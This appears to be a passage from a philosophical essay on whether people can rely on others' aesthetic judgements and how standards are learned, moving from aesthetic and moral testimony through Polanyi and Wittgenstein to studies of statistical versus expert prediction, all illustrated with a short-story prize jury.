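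A more radical version of the argument holds that a hearer who hasn't seen the work doesn't fully understand what the speaker is telling her, because every beautiful thing is beautiful in its own way. Malcolm Budd answered that understanding that a door is green likewise requires some experience of green, but not of that door's exact shade. *Aesthetic Testimony and Aesthetic Concepts* makes the narrower claim that some aesthetic concepts are too fine-grained to learn from certain forms of testimony. This seems right. If a colleague praises a special dryness in the ferry story's dialogue, the newcomer may not know exactly what quality the colleague means, but can still gather that it counts in the story's favour.

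### "Delicious, but I've never tasted it"

The remaining argument starts from how people talk. "Lisbon is the capital of Portugal, but I've never been there" sounds natural, while "*Guernica* is harrowing, but I've never seen it" sounds wrong. Pessimists explain the difference by saying that the second speaker has no right to believe that the painting is harrowing.

Praising a painting sounds odd when the speaker hasn't seen it, and adding "but I haven't seen it" makes the oddity more obvious. This counts against the explanation, which an optimist might offer, that the speaker only gives the false impression of having seen the painting. A speaker can normally cancel a misleading suggestion, as when someone who says that Jill has four cars adds that she may have more.

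Meskin and Robson (2015), in *Taste and Acquaintance*, looked for an explanation in the way people talk about food. It is just as strange to call the house red delicious and add that you have never tasted it. Yet restaurant critics describe flavours to readers who haven't tasted the dishes, and water companies employ professional tasters, which would be pointless if nobody could learn from their reports. Meskin and Robson also noticed that a diner about to try a dish for the first time can say "this will taste delicious", but not "this tastes delicious". She has the same evidence for both, so the problem with the second can't be a lack of evidence. They suggest that hearers take the second sentence as a report of an experience she hasn't had.

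Fileva makes a similar point with a case from Rebecca West's novel *The Fountain Overflows*. Miss Beevor, a violin teacher with no talent, believes that her equally untalented pupil Cordelia is a genius. She takes Cordelia to play for Hans Fechter, a famous teacher. The playing angers him, and he says so cruelly. Miss Beevor would mislead people if she announced Fechter's verdict as if she had heard the faults herself. But she could naturally say that Fechter thinks the playing mediocre and that she believes him, since this makes clear that her belief rests on his word.

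McKinnon (2016), in *How to Be an Optimist about Aesthetic Testimony*, goes further and defends second-hand assertions themselves as appropriate. Optimists don't need to go that far, because they can agree that the remark about *Guernica* is inappropriate but deny that this has any bearing on the belief.

### Lost paintings, unseen coasts and paid advice

Pessimists rely heavily on examples like Harry's and Evelyn's, in which a person could go and look. Optimists cite other examples. No painting by the Greek artist Apelles survives, but many people believe, on the word of ancient writers, that his work was beautiful. Travellers believe a coast is beautiful before they visit it. Laetz drew attention to lost works, and Meskin to natural beauty and mathematical proofs.

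Simon Blackburn points out that some apparent verdicts are really reports of what other people think. This is plausible for "Cleopatra was the most beautiful woman in the ancient world", since nobody saying it has compared her with the other candidates. It is less plausible for the coast, because a family that drives six hours to see it presumably believes something about the coast and not just about its reputation. Hopkins replies that the norm against borrowing sometimes lapses. Optimists may fairly ask why it lapses in these cases and not in Harry's.

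Hopkins allows people to rely on another person's verdict in one kind of case. Someone who wants to see a film can't watch everything showing to find out which is best, and choosing at random is risky, so she may rely on a friend. But once she has seen the film, Hopkins thinks, her friend's view should "count for nothing" in her assessment of it.

Fileva replies that this is true of a friend who is no better a judge than she is. People ask such friends to find out what they will enjoy, and after the film they know. Someone who wanted to know how good the film was would ask a better judge, and would have no reason to forget the answer after seeing it. Fileva's optimism about testimony extends only to better judges. She thinks a passer-by's opinion of a painting gives little reason to believe anything about it, although a passer-by's word about the weather is good enough.

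In *The Uses of Aesthetic Testimony*, Nguyen (2017) describes two people who still trust others' judgement after hearing the music themselves. Tim has heard a jazz album several times and doesn't like it. Jane, a jazz musician whose taste he admires, tells him that he is missing its brilliance, so he buys a copy and listens again. In the second case, a parent can't hear anything worthwhile in rap, however many albums the child plays. A friend who teaches music theory explains that rap is a complicated and valuable form, and the parent pays for lessons. Neither is choosing blindly, so Hopkins's explanation doesn't cover them. The parent's case also counts against Whiting's suggestion that people act only on beliefs about what somebody likes, because the parent already knew that the child liked rap and consulted the friend to find out whether it was any good.

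### The test of time as testimony

Pessimists hold that other people's praise is no basis for a belief about a work's merit, while Hume's test of time holds that lasting praise reveals merit. Nobody alive has observed readers enjoying Homer in ancient Athens. We know that his poems have lasted from praise that people recorded and others passed on. Robson concludes that the test consists mostly of testimony, so one cannot accept both the test and pessimism. He thinks pessimists should give up their view, since someone who has never heard Beethoven's music but knows his reputation surely knows something about how good it is.

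Anthony Savile's account of the test of time requires only that a work survive in people's attention for the right sort of reasons, but applying it still seems to require testimony. Robson's counterexample is William McGonagall, whose poem about the Tay Bridge disaster is still in print more than a century after his death. Readers give it close attention as a poem because it is so bad. To exclude McGonagall, Savile would have to count only favourable attention, and we learn that attention was favourable mainly from what people said.

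A pessimist might ask how a thousand critics could establish what one can't. Robson gives Hume's answer, that fashion or friendship may sway any single critic but can't explain centuries of agreement.

He adds that first-hand experience is less secure than pessimists assume. Ayumi Yamada found in 2009 that people asked to explain what they liked about two paintings tended to prefer the representational one to the abstract one, while those asked what they disliked were more likely to dislike the representational one. A viewer's response may therefore depend on a question that has nothing to do with either painting, whereas critics over several centuries will have encountered a work in all sorts of circumstances.

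A work's reputation may be unreliable too, since famous works may stay famous partly because people keep seeing them. James Cutting found that his students came to like impressionist paintings more when he showed them more often, even if the students didn't realise they had seen them before. But Meskin and colleagues later found that people liked pictures by the popular American painter Thomas Kinkade less after repeated exposure. Robson points out that if exposure distorts the canon, it does so by distorting individual viewers' responses, so it gives no reason to prefer first-hand judgement. This is a good reply to the pessimist, but it doesn't show that the canon is sound.

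Like Windsor's defence of Hume, Robson's argument depends on most critics having judged for themselves, as he acknowledges. Kant's young poet therefore helps the rest of us by refusing to listen to his friends, because his eventual agreement will be better evidence if he reaches it on his own. A rule against adopting other people's verdicts could be useful among critics even if their readers have no reason to follow it.

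### Whom to believe

Meskin thinks that people hesitate to accept others' verdicts on art because informants about art are less reliable than informants about trains or the weather, so no special rule is needed to explain the hesitation. Some informants, out of snobbery, praise what they think they ought to admire, and many lack the education to judge well. In principle, a hearer who found a competent and honest informant could learn about art from her, just as he could learn about other subjects from other people.

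A reliable judge is hard to find. Wallbank argues that the real obstacle may be that we can't tell how reliable people are, even when they are reliable. The newcomer could compare her scores with a colleague's for thirty old entries, but even agreement on twenty-seven would show only that their tastes are similar. Two people with the same weakness for sad endings would agree just as often.

Hopkins warns against using this difficulty to discredit testimony. If the newcomer can't trust her colleague's taste without an independent check, she can't trust her own without one either, and she should have no opinion even about the stories she has read. The difficulty therefore gives her no reason to prefer her own verdict to her colleague's.

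She can get slightly better evidence from the stories on which they disagreed. Suppose she rereads them a year later, having forgotten her colleague's scores, and finds that her opinions have moved towards those scores. If the colleague's old scores predict her present opinions better than her own old scores do, the colleague had probably noticed things she hadn't yet. This isn't conclusive, since a year on the jury might have given her its prejudices as well as its skill. But it is evidence of more than shared taste, because they disagreed when they first scored the stories.

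People are reluctant to adopt another person's verdict even in examples that stipulate that the speaker is an excellent judge, so unreliable informants can't be the whole explanation. Fileva explains much of the rest by self-interest. Most people want to find things they enjoy and to think well of their own taste, and deferring can interfere with both. A man who learns that his favourite novels are worthless may enjoy them less and gain nothing in return. On this account, it isn't improper for him to defer, but doing so often leaves him worse off. The balance of reasons changes when a decision affects other people. Fileva's examples are Miss Beevor, who must decide whether to encourage Cordelia to attempt a career, and a member of a literary prize committee.

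### Moral testimony

Many philosophers now find moral testimony at least as troubling as aesthetic testimony, although Wollheim contrasted aesthetic judgements with moral knowledge, as if people could easily pass moral knowledge on. In a 2009 paper, Hills imagines Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat but has realised that it raises moral questions. Without thinking further, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Eleanor may well know that eating meat is wrong, but she hasn't acquired moral understanding, which Hills considers vital to virtue and to morally worthy action. Moral understanding is a set of abilities, such as explaining why an act is wrong and working out whether a slightly different act would be wrong too. Routley (2024), in *Are the problems of moral and aesthetic testimony a unified problem*, classes Hills's view of such cases as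 unusability pessimism.

Sarah McGrath argues that if there are moral facts, some people presumably know more of them than others do, and asking those people should be as ordinary as asking a mechanic about a car. If it isn't, moral realists need to explain why.

Paulina Sliwa (*In Defense of Moral Testimony*, 2012) argues that there is nothing to explain, because moral testimony is no more problematic than any other kind. She points out that people commonly ask friends for moral advice. Eleanor's case may also mislead, because thoughtful people disagree about eating meat, so it would be hard to know whose word to take even if deferring were entirely proper. This applies Meskin's explanation to ethics.

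Karen Jones's work on moral blind spots provides a case in which deferring to others seems better than refusing to. A male chief executive sees no sexism in his company, but the women who work there tell him it is persistent. If he waited until he could see it himself, a defect in him might keep him waiting for ever. His best course is to admit that he is a poor judge of this and believe them.

Acquaintance can't explain both kinds of reluctance, because nobody has to witness a particular act of cruelty to judge that it was wrong. Understanding is a better candidate, since neither Eleanor nor Evelyn grasps the reasons. But the two cases differ in their practical consequences. Evelyn can suspend judgement on *Citizen Kane* indefinitely without harming anyone. Eleanor has to eat something tonight, and if a friend with good judgement tells her that a meal is wrong, she has some reason to avoid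 it even if she can't explain why. Hills may be right that she would deserve less credit for this than someone who understood, but the animal would be no worse off for her lack of understanding.

### Believing and acting

Acting on a borrowed verdict is sometimes sensible and sometimes absurd, so the rule that the examples so far might suggest, that people may act on such verdicts but not believe them, is too simple. Nguyen shows this with two cases developed from one of Julia Driver's. In the first, a very rich man buys a painting by Turner because art historians assure him that it is extremely beautiful. He has studied it for a long time, sees nothing in it and has given up hoping to. He hangs it in his bedroom for the rest of his life, confident that it makes the room more beautiful. This is absurd, even though he hasn't asserted anything to anybody. In the second, the director of a small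 museum, who can't see the painting's beauty either, relies on the same experts and hangs it in the museum. That seems sensible, and a director who knows that she has no feeling for Rococo art ought to take advice before buying any.

Nguyen uses these cases against several of the accounts above. If people hesitated only because good informants are scarce, as Meskin holds, they should hesitate equally over a painting for the bedroom and one for the museum, since the experts are the same. Robson suggests elsewhere that second-hand praise is objectionable because it gives a false impression of the speaker's discernment. If so, the museum case should seem worse, because more people will see the painting there.

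Budd's distinction between knowing that a work is graceful and appreciating its grace explains more. The museum director needs only the knowledge, while the owner of the bedroom needs to appreciate the painting. Nguyen thinks this is nearly right, but he still finds one implication strange: a listener could happily claim to know, on Jane's word, that the jazz album is beautiful while admitting that he has never managed to hear its beauty.

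Nguyen prefers to separate two properties, using John McDowell's account of fear. A grizzly bear merits fear and a caterpillar doesn't, regardless of who is frightened of them. Similarly, Nguyen suggests, a painting may merit being found beautiful even if a viewer is unmoved. Experts can tell the viewer about the merit, but the viewer isn't entitled to call the painting beautiful without qualification unless he has felt its beauty himself. Nguyen admits that his case against Budd rests on delicate intuitions that some readers won't share. The two accounts lead to the same advice about the bedroom and the museum, so a juror doesn't have to choose between them.

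Her vote is like the museum's case. Suppose the newcomer has read the ornate wedding story three times and finds it merely fussy, but a colleague she has good reason to trust ranks it first. She may believe it probably deserves the prize and vote for it, as long as she doesn't pretend to have enjoyed it. But she should tell the other jurors that she is voting on her colleague's word, because otherwise they will count one judgement of the story as two.

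## Standards learned by training with others

If the newcomer votes for the wedding story on her colleague's word, she will need his word again next year, when the entries are different. He could instead go through the story with her until she sees what he sees in it. Several twentieth-century philosophers thought that experienced judges pass on an ability this way, and that verdicts and rules can't replace that ability. A beginner acquires it by judging one case after another beside someone who already has it.

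### Learning by example

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, defended this view in *Personal Knowledge* (1958). He started from the observation that skilled performers follow rules they don't know they are following. Steven Shapin gives an example in *An Example of the Good Life*, an essay on Polanyi in the *London Review of Books*. People who can ride a bicycle can't write instructions that would let a non-cyclist get on and ride off. Polanyi called such knowledge tacit. He later explained that we can describe what we attend to, but are often unsure about what we merely rely on while attending to something else. A juror who is wondering whether a character is lying may rely on the length of the character's sentences without noticing it.

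He thought that wine tasters and doctors depend on it. In one passage he describes a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. At first the student sees only the heart, the ribs and a few blotches, and the experts seem to be making up the rest. After listening to them for some weeks while looking at new cases, the student gradually forgets about the ribs and begins to see the lungs.

Polanyi regarded the rules of an art as maxims, which help only people who can fit them into their practical knowledge. The rule about earned endings likewise helps only a juror who can already judge endings.

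Polanyi wrote, "To learn by example is to submit to authority." The apprentice trusts the master's methods before she can tell why they work, and by imitating him she picks up rules that even he couldn't state. A craft can survive this way without being written down. The risk is that neither of them can inspect everything she learns.

Ludwig Wittgenstein describes similar teaching in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher shows a pupil how to continue an ornamental pattern, the pupil tries, and the teacher encourages him or holds him back. Wittgenstein distinguishes teaching that applies only to the examples given from teaching that "points beyond" them, and the newcomer needs the second kind.

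Unlike Polanyi, Wittgenstein doubted that a teacher's examples hint at hidden rules. He thought that a teacher who explains a pattern by examples tells the pupil no less than he knows himself. If someone keeps asking the teacher why he continues the pattern as he does, he soon runs out of reasons and continues without them. If Wittgenstein is right, a good judge may have no complete set of rules for others to extract later.

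Near the end of the book, Wittgenstein asks whether anyone can be an expert on whether a person's expression of feeling is genuine. People often disagree about this and may be unable to convince each other. He still thinks that some people judge better than others, and those who know people well generally make more accurate predictions. A person can learn to judge better through experience, but not by taking a course. A teacher helps by giving "the right tip" from time to time. There are rules, but they don't form a system, and only experienced people can apply them properly.

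The evidence in such cases includes what Wittgenstein calls "imponderable" evidence, such as subtleties of glance, gesture and tone. He thought such evidence could sometimes be checked. Someone may be convinced by the look of a picture that it is genuine, and documents may later prove him right, but no such document will turn up for the wedding story.

### Agreement in judgements

Wittgenstein also thought that people can't communicate unless they agree in many of their judgements as well as in their definitions. His example is measurement. Suppose two carpenters accept the same definition of a metre but get very different results whenever they measure the same plank. We would hesitate to say they were measuring it, because what counts as measuring depends partly on getting fairly constant results.

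*Philosophical Investigations* considers and rejects the objection that, on this view, human agreement decides what is true. The agreement Wittgenstein has in mind is in language and "form of life", and people who share these can still all be wrong about, for example, the length of a particular plank.

Similarly, the jurors can discuss whether a story is "sentimental" because they apply the word alike in clear cases. If the newcomer calls every story with a death in it sentimental, she probably hasn't learned how they use the word. If she applies it as they do in clear cases but calls the ferry story sentimental, she disagrees with them about the story, and she may be right. Their agreement in clear cases therefore doesn't settle the hard ones.

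In the same book, Wittgenstein imagines someone who records a sensation in a diary, using a sign that nobody else could understand. He argues that this person can't distinguish using the sign correctly from merely seeming to. The argument doesn't apply to a reader who prefers to judge alone, because she uses ordinary words and other people can correct her use of them. Training with others may be the best way to learn to judge, but this argument doesn't show that it is the only way.

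### How critics teach without proof

A critic's reasons for a verdict seldom prove it, and in *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959) the British philosopher Frank Sibley explained why. He distinguished features that anyone with normal eyes, ears and intelligence can detect from qualities that take some taste or sensitivity to perceive. Critics describe these qualities with adjectives such as "delicate" and phrases such as "sets up a tension" and "holds it together". Sibley held that they always depend on ordinary features. A vase may be delicate because of its pale colours and curving lines. But no list of ordinary features logically guarantees that a vase is delicate the way four equal sides and four right angles guarantee that a figure is square. Someone can accept the whole list and still deny, without contradicting himself, that the vase is delicate.

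*Aesthetic Communication* (Page, 2025) traces the standard account of criticism, on which a critic gives "directions for perceiving", to a suggestion the American philosopher Arnold Isenberg made in 1949. Isenberg's example is the critic Ludwig Goldscheider's remark about a wavelike contour in El Greco's *The Burial of Count Orgaz*. A viewer who hears this knows to look for a line that isn't straight, rather than a colour or a mass. The words can't convey exactly what the contour is like, so the viewer has to find it in the painting. The critic succeeds when the viewer sees the same thing the critic does.

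On this account, a critic's reason has its effect only if the listener looks and perceives the quality himself, rather than deducing the verdict from the reason. Hume's readers perceive quality in this way when someone points out a fine stroke.

Jeremy Page thinks that Isenberg leaves out much of what critics do. Page considers T. J. Clark's discussion of Nicolas Poussin's *Landscape with a Man Killed by a Snake*. Clark thinks the painting's balance centres on a brightly lit woman on a path. Her "beckoning lightness", he says, allows the painting to accommodate the darkness of nature, which appears as a snake devouring a dead man. A reader who has never seen the painting can learn from Clark that it is balanced, but not whether the light makes up for the darkness or merely exists beside it.

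Directing the reader's eyes to the woman wouldn't be enough either. Clark also explains that he takes the painting to be about how much death and terror nature can contain while people still value it. With this in mind, a viewer can see how a running man is caught between the woman's gesture and the corpse that holds his gaze. Page concludes that such communication typically fails unless the listener knows the work and can at least partly share the critic's understanding of it. Page thinks Clark does put the painting's particular balance into words, but the words are very hard to understand without the painting.

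Page limits this claim to remarks about what is distinctive in a work. He accepts that people who don't know a work can understand general praise of it, and may have good reason to believe that praise. The prize office can therefore tell buyers that the wedding story is moving, but a juror who wants to explain what is distinctive about it needs listeners who have read it.

Page's test of success requires the listener to experience the quality and to be able to paraphrase the critic's remark and elaborate on it in a way that fits what the critic meant. This is useful to a teacher, who can't observe the pupil's experience but can hear the paraphrase. However, it tests only whether the pupil has understood the critic, and the critic may be wrong.

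### A lesson on the wedding story

The newcomer thinks the wedding story's long descriptions of flowers, dishes and table linen are fussy. Her colleague asks her to look at what the characters are talking about just before each one begins. He doesn't argue that ornate prose can be good, which she already knows.

She reads it again and notices that the descriptions usually come just after somebody has mentioned the groom's brother, who isn't there. The family changes the subject, and so does the narrator. The descriptions had seemed decorative, but now they seem anxious. She can see the mentions of the brother on the page and hear the change of tone, so she isn't taking her colleague's word for it, though she probably wouldn't have noticed it without his tip.

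If she only repeats that the descriptions are evasive, neither of them can tell whether she has learned anything. Finding an instance he didn't mention is better evidence, such as a toast near the end in which someone finally names the brother and the prose turns plain. A harder test comes next season, when two entries are full of ornate description and she can say, before hearing his opinion, that it has a purpose in one and is padding in the other. She might also use what he taught her to correct him, if she tells him that the device goes on too long in the middle of the wedding story and he looks again and agrees.

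### How scientists keep common standards

If every apprentice learned only from one master, there might be as many standards as masters. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), Polanyi explains how scientists avoid this. No scientist understands more than a tiny part of science, but each can judge work in the fields next to his own. An astronomer can't judge a paper in medicine, but chains of overlapping fields connect the two. Polanyi thinks scientists in neighbouring fields keep each other's standards consistent by judging the same work, and that this keeps standards uniform along the whole chain. Scientific opinion is therefore spread across many minds, and each scientist accepts most of it at second hand.

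Scientists judge whether a result is plausible, accurate, important and interesting, and these tests favour work that fits current beliefs. But scientists also prize originality, which rewards departing from those beliefs. Polanyi says that scientists teach the accepted view so that a novice can eventually make contact with reality himself and gain "independent grounds for opposing it".

The chain is weaker than Polanyi suggests, because small differences between neighbours can add up to a large difference between its ends. It could also hold everyone to the same mistaken standard. Polanyi recalls that in 1947 Lord Rayleigh published simple experiments whose results, if true, would have been more revolutionary than the discovery of nuclear fission. Physicists could find no fault in the experiments, but nobody believed the results or bothered to repeat the work. Polanyi thinks they missed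 nothing by ignoring it, but the same training might have led them to ignore an equally surprising result that was true.

He admits that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work for a time, but thinks this is worth accepting to keep out cranks. Unlike a jury, scientists can go on doing experiments, and Planck's quantum theory won final acceptance after eleven years.

### Telling training from indoctrination

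Suppose the newcomer's colleague also has a prejudice against dialect. He shows her a conversation between two fishermen and asks her to hear how slack it is. She listens, and it sounds slack to her too. The following year she notices the same slackness in three new entries without his help, and describes it in her own words. This lesson has passed nearly every test that the lesson on the wedding story passed, and in both cases it seems to her that she has learned to hear something that was there all along.

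She can make some progress by asking what the slackness consists of. If she points to repetitions and unfinished sentences, she can look for them in conversations in standard English that she has admired. If she finds as many there and they never bothered her, she was probably objecting to the dialect. But like Hume's appeal to rules that the bad critic already accepts, this test detects only inconsistency, so she would pass if she were equally hard on repetition everywhere.

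If the other jurors learned from the same colleague, asking them won't help much. Wittgenstein compares a person who checks one memory against another to someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure its reports are true. A reader who trained elsewhere would be a better check.

The prize office can also test the jury from outside. It could put the fishermen's story into standard spelling, change nothing else, and give each version to different jurors who haven't read the other. If the standard version scores much higher, and the jurors who marked down the original complained only about its plot, their stated reasons probably weren't the real ones. The result wouldn't be conclusive if the jury was small or the dialect really did weaken the story. Outsiders can judge a training more confidently when they can see whether its pupils' verdicts prove right, because reliable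 intuition depends on learning from such results.

Polanyi's remark about independent grounds suggests another test: whether pupils ever persuade their teachers. If every newcomer for thirty years has ended up agreeing with the senior jurors, the seniors may be excellent judges, but more likely the training discourages dissent. It is a better sign if newcomers sometimes change the seniors' minds, though they can also persuade them to follow a fashion.

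Some prejudices may be so widespread that neither teachers nor pupils think to question them. *Artificial Intelligence and Aesthetic Judgment* (Hullman, Holtzman and Gelman, 2023) argues that the way people interpret art in museums is not an innate human faculty. Visitors read the placard to place a work in its period, and also look to it for some timeless truth about humanity. Drawing on the art historian Donald Preziosi, the paper argues that art historians, critics and museums developed this habit to serve social purposes. Sixteenth-century collectors crowded paintings together with skulls, stuffed animals and scientific instruments. Nineteenth-century museums gave works space on the wall and arranged them into a story of progress, in which a European view of other cultures passed for a neutral one. The rise of taste also encouraged people to think of artists as solitary geniuses, even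 though Rembrandt and Rodin relied on apprentices. Hullman and colleagues think people now bring the same habits to AI-generated text and pictures, looking for a human essence that they can't define.

Their essay is an interpretation of history, and it doesn't show that judgements formed in this way are wrong. Many maps that armies commissioned for their own purposes could still be accurate. But a traveller can check a map against the ground, whereas a juror can't so easily check whether she is right to value an individual voice. The history does show that a way of reading can come to feel like simply seeing what is there, even though people had to invent and teach it.

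A juror who has learned to value an individual voice may dismiss an entry that uses the stock phrases and repeated episodes of a traditional tale. Someone who grew up with such tales might show her how each repetition changes what the listener expects. If she then hears this herself, and finds it in other tales without prompting, her earlier training probably left something out. The prize office therefore has good reason to choose its next juror from outside the group in which the present jurors trained.

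## Standards fitted to data

A juror who trained elsewhere brings her own habits, so the prize office might prefer to rank entries without jurors. A clerk could fit a rule to past entries and their outcomes, then use it to score and rank the new ones. Researchers have compared this procedure with expert judgement since the 1920s, mostly on questions about patients, students and prisoners, and have usually found it at least as accurate as the experts.

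### Clerks and clinicians

The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In clinical prediction, an expert looks over the facts about a person and forms an impression of what will happen. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule combines the facts, so the same facts always give the same answer.

Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces one of Meehl's examples, in which a clerk and counsellors predicted the first-term grades of 162 students who entered the University of Minnesota in 1939. The clerk put each student's school rank and aptitude-test score into an equation fitted to earlier students. The counsellors, most of whom had doctorates, had the same two numbers, several other test scores and an eight-page form, and also interviewed the student. Correlation measures how closely predictions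 follow outcomes, with 0 meaning no relation and 1 a perfect one. The clerk's predictions correlated .45 with the men's grades and .70 with the women's, while the counsellors' correlated .35 and .69.

The sociologist Ernest Burgess used an even simpler rule in 1928 to predict which Illinois prisoners would succeed on parole. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age and type of crime, and counted how many were favourable. His predictions of success were right 76 per cent of the time, slightly less often than those of two prison psychiatrists (85 and 80 per cent), who were free to skip doubtful cases. His predictions of failure were right 69 per cent of the time, compared with 30 and 51 per cent for the psychiatrists.

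Meehl found between 16 and 20 studies comparing statistical predictions with clinicians' predictions, depending on how strictly he counted. In all but one, the statistical method did about as well as the clinicians or better. Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996). Meehl was cautious in 1954 because nearly all the studies were about predicting reoffending, recovery from psychosis or success in training, and he often knew little about how skilled the clinicians were.

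By 1996 there was much more evidence, and Grove and Meehl describe a review of 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Formulas were more accurate in 64 studies, clinicians were more accurate in 8, and the two were about even in 64. A study counted for one side only if the gap in accuracy was at least roughly that between 50 and 60 per cent of predictions correct. In most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula. Their experience made little difference, and the eight studies that favoured them had nothing obvious in common. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average.

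Almost half of these comparisons were ties, and doctors' prognoses are still often about as accurate as a formula's. Grove and Meehl count ties in the formula's favour because it is usually cheaper. Cost is a good reason for a hospital with thousands of patients to use a formula, but a weaker one for a prize whose organisers want people to read the stories anyway.

Meehl reports a study of 543 students in which counsellors who could see the formula's answer and overrule it tended to be less accurate than the formula alone, although the difference was only of borderline significance.

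*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) argues that Meehl's result still holds, but only when there are few possible outcomes, the data are machine-readable, and predictions are scored on average. A prize fits these conditions awkwardly. Somebody has to judge a story's ending before it can go into a formula, and a rule that chose better winners on average over twenty years might still miss the one masterpiece.

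### Why crude formulas do well

The inputs to a formula can be impressions. In a 1941 study that Grove and Meehl describe, a researcher predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy by adding up 30 ratings, some as vague as whether a patient had an "anal-erotic" character. Among patients who went into remission, the scale's predictions were correct for about 90 per cent and the psychiatric staff's for about 52 per cent.

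Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, explains such results by saying that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. The doctors' overall ratings of severity had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival. On this evidence, the prize office should ask jurors to mark dialogue, structure and ending separately, and have the clerk add up the marks.

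The choice of weights may hardly matter. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Dawes calls the model "proper" if its weights are the ones that best predict the outcome, and "improper" if they come from anywhere else. At the University of Oregon, he tried to predict how highly the psychology faculty would later rate 111 graduate students. When he fitted the weights to half the students, the predictions for the other half correlated .38 with the faculty's ratings. Weighting test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college equally gave a correlation of .48. The admissions committee's judgements correlated .19, though Dawes could use only 23 students for that comparison.

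Equal weights can beat fitted ones because a formula fitted to a small sample also fits chance patterns in that sample. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 or 20 cases per feature before they outperform equal weights. Changing the weights also changes the ranking less than one might expect. If two features are unrelated, a score that counts the first double still correlates at .80 with one that counts the second double.

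Robyn Dawes's most famous formula was the rate at which a couple made love minus the rate at which they argued. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, retells the finding that 28 of 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued, while all 12 unhappy couples argued more often. Harford adds that researchers should ask about happiness before the couples start counting, noting that one woman decided to get a divorce after looking at her totals.

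### A model of the judge

All these formulas depend on recorded outcomes, at least to show that they work. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) tested whether a formula built without any outcomes could improve on a judge. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had each tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 861 personality-test profiles. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear model that predicted the psychologist's verdicts from the 11 scores in each profile. He then checked both the models and the psychologists against the hospitals' diagnoses, which he had not used to fit the models. For 86 per cent of the psychologists, the model was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated.

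Goldberg's explanation is that judges get bored or tired and give different verdicts on the same evidence. Wine judges do this too. A fitted model applies a judge's general policy without this variation.

In an invented example, a juror's policy is to score six stories by adding her marks for dialogue and ending. She reads three in the morning, when she is cheerful and gives each an extra point, and three in the evening, when she is tired and takes a point off each. The prize office also gives every story to ten outside readers and counts how many finish it.

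| Story | Dialogue | Ending | Read in the | Juror's score | Fitted rule | Readers who finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | morning | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | evening | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 2 | morning | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 2 | evening | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| E | 4 | 4 | morning | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| F | 4 | 4 | evening | 7 | 8 | 8 |

A rule fitted to her scores recovers "dialogue plus ending", because her good and bad moods cancel out. Her scores differ from the number of readers who finished by a total of six points, and the rule's scores differ by four. Her scores have a correlation of .76 with the number who finished, and the rule's have a correlation of .89, although nobody used those numbers to fit the rule. Her mood happened to make her scores for C and D exactly right, but she couldn't count on that next year.

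Real judges may also notice things that the rule leaves out, and Goldberg used an equation that allows for this:

judge's accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + the contribution of anything valid that the linear models miss

Here Rₑ is how well the best linear formula predicts the diagnoses, G is how closely the judge's policy matches that formula, and Rₛ is how consistently the judge follows the policy. A model of the judge follows the policy perfectly, so its accuracy is G × Rₑ. For the typical psychologist, G = .68, Rₑ = .46 and Rₛ = .77. The policy alone would therefore have given a correlation of about .31, and departures from it would have cut this to .24 if they were unrelated to the diagnoses. The psychologists achieved .28, so some of those departures reflected insight. The model leaves out both this insight and the psychologists' inconsistency, and its correlation was only .03 higher than theirs.

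The average of all 29 psychologists' verdicts had a correlation of .35, which was better than a model of a typical psychologist achieved. Modelling this average did not improve the result further, probably because averaging had already removed most of the random variation. A jury that averages five independent scores gets part of the same benefit.

Neither method removes an error that the judges share. Goldberg quotes Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser's warning that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a model of them will reproduce it. A model of the juror who dislikes dialect would mark dialect down every time, even on days when he would have let it pass.

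Dawes doubted that these models captured much skill. He and Bernard Corrigan compared them with models that fixed the direction in which each feature counted but set the size of its weight at random. The table gives average correlations with the outcome for the four studies that used real people's records.

| Outcome predicted | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
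|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged in Illinois | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings in Oregon | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |

In four of the five studies, random weights did about as well as the judges' own policies, or better. The judges' policies did better in the fifth, a laboratory task about ellipses. So the judges mostly contributed knowledge of the direction of each feature's effect, which a sensible beginner might also have had.

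Some of Goldberg's psychologists had excellent policies, and the best model reached .43, but he found no reliable way to identify these psychologists without the diagnoses. Consistency in following a policy was unrelated to accuracy. Models of psychologists who agreed closely with the group did about as well as the group, while models of those who disagreed with it did either much better or much worse. A prize office looking for its best juror therefore has reason not to quickly dismiss one who disagrees with the others.

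### The price of Bordeaux

Wine seems closer to literature than parole does, since people buy it for the pleasure it gives. Ashenfelter (2007), in *Predicting the Quality and Prices of Bordeaux Wines*, tries to predict how good a vintage will be without tasting it. Young red Bordeaux is harsh, and its quality becomes clear only after years in the bottle. Orley Ashenfelter, an economist at Princeton, took auction prices for mature wines from the vintages of 1952 to 1980, leaving out two that had almost disappeared from the market, and fitted them to the weather in which the grapes had grown:

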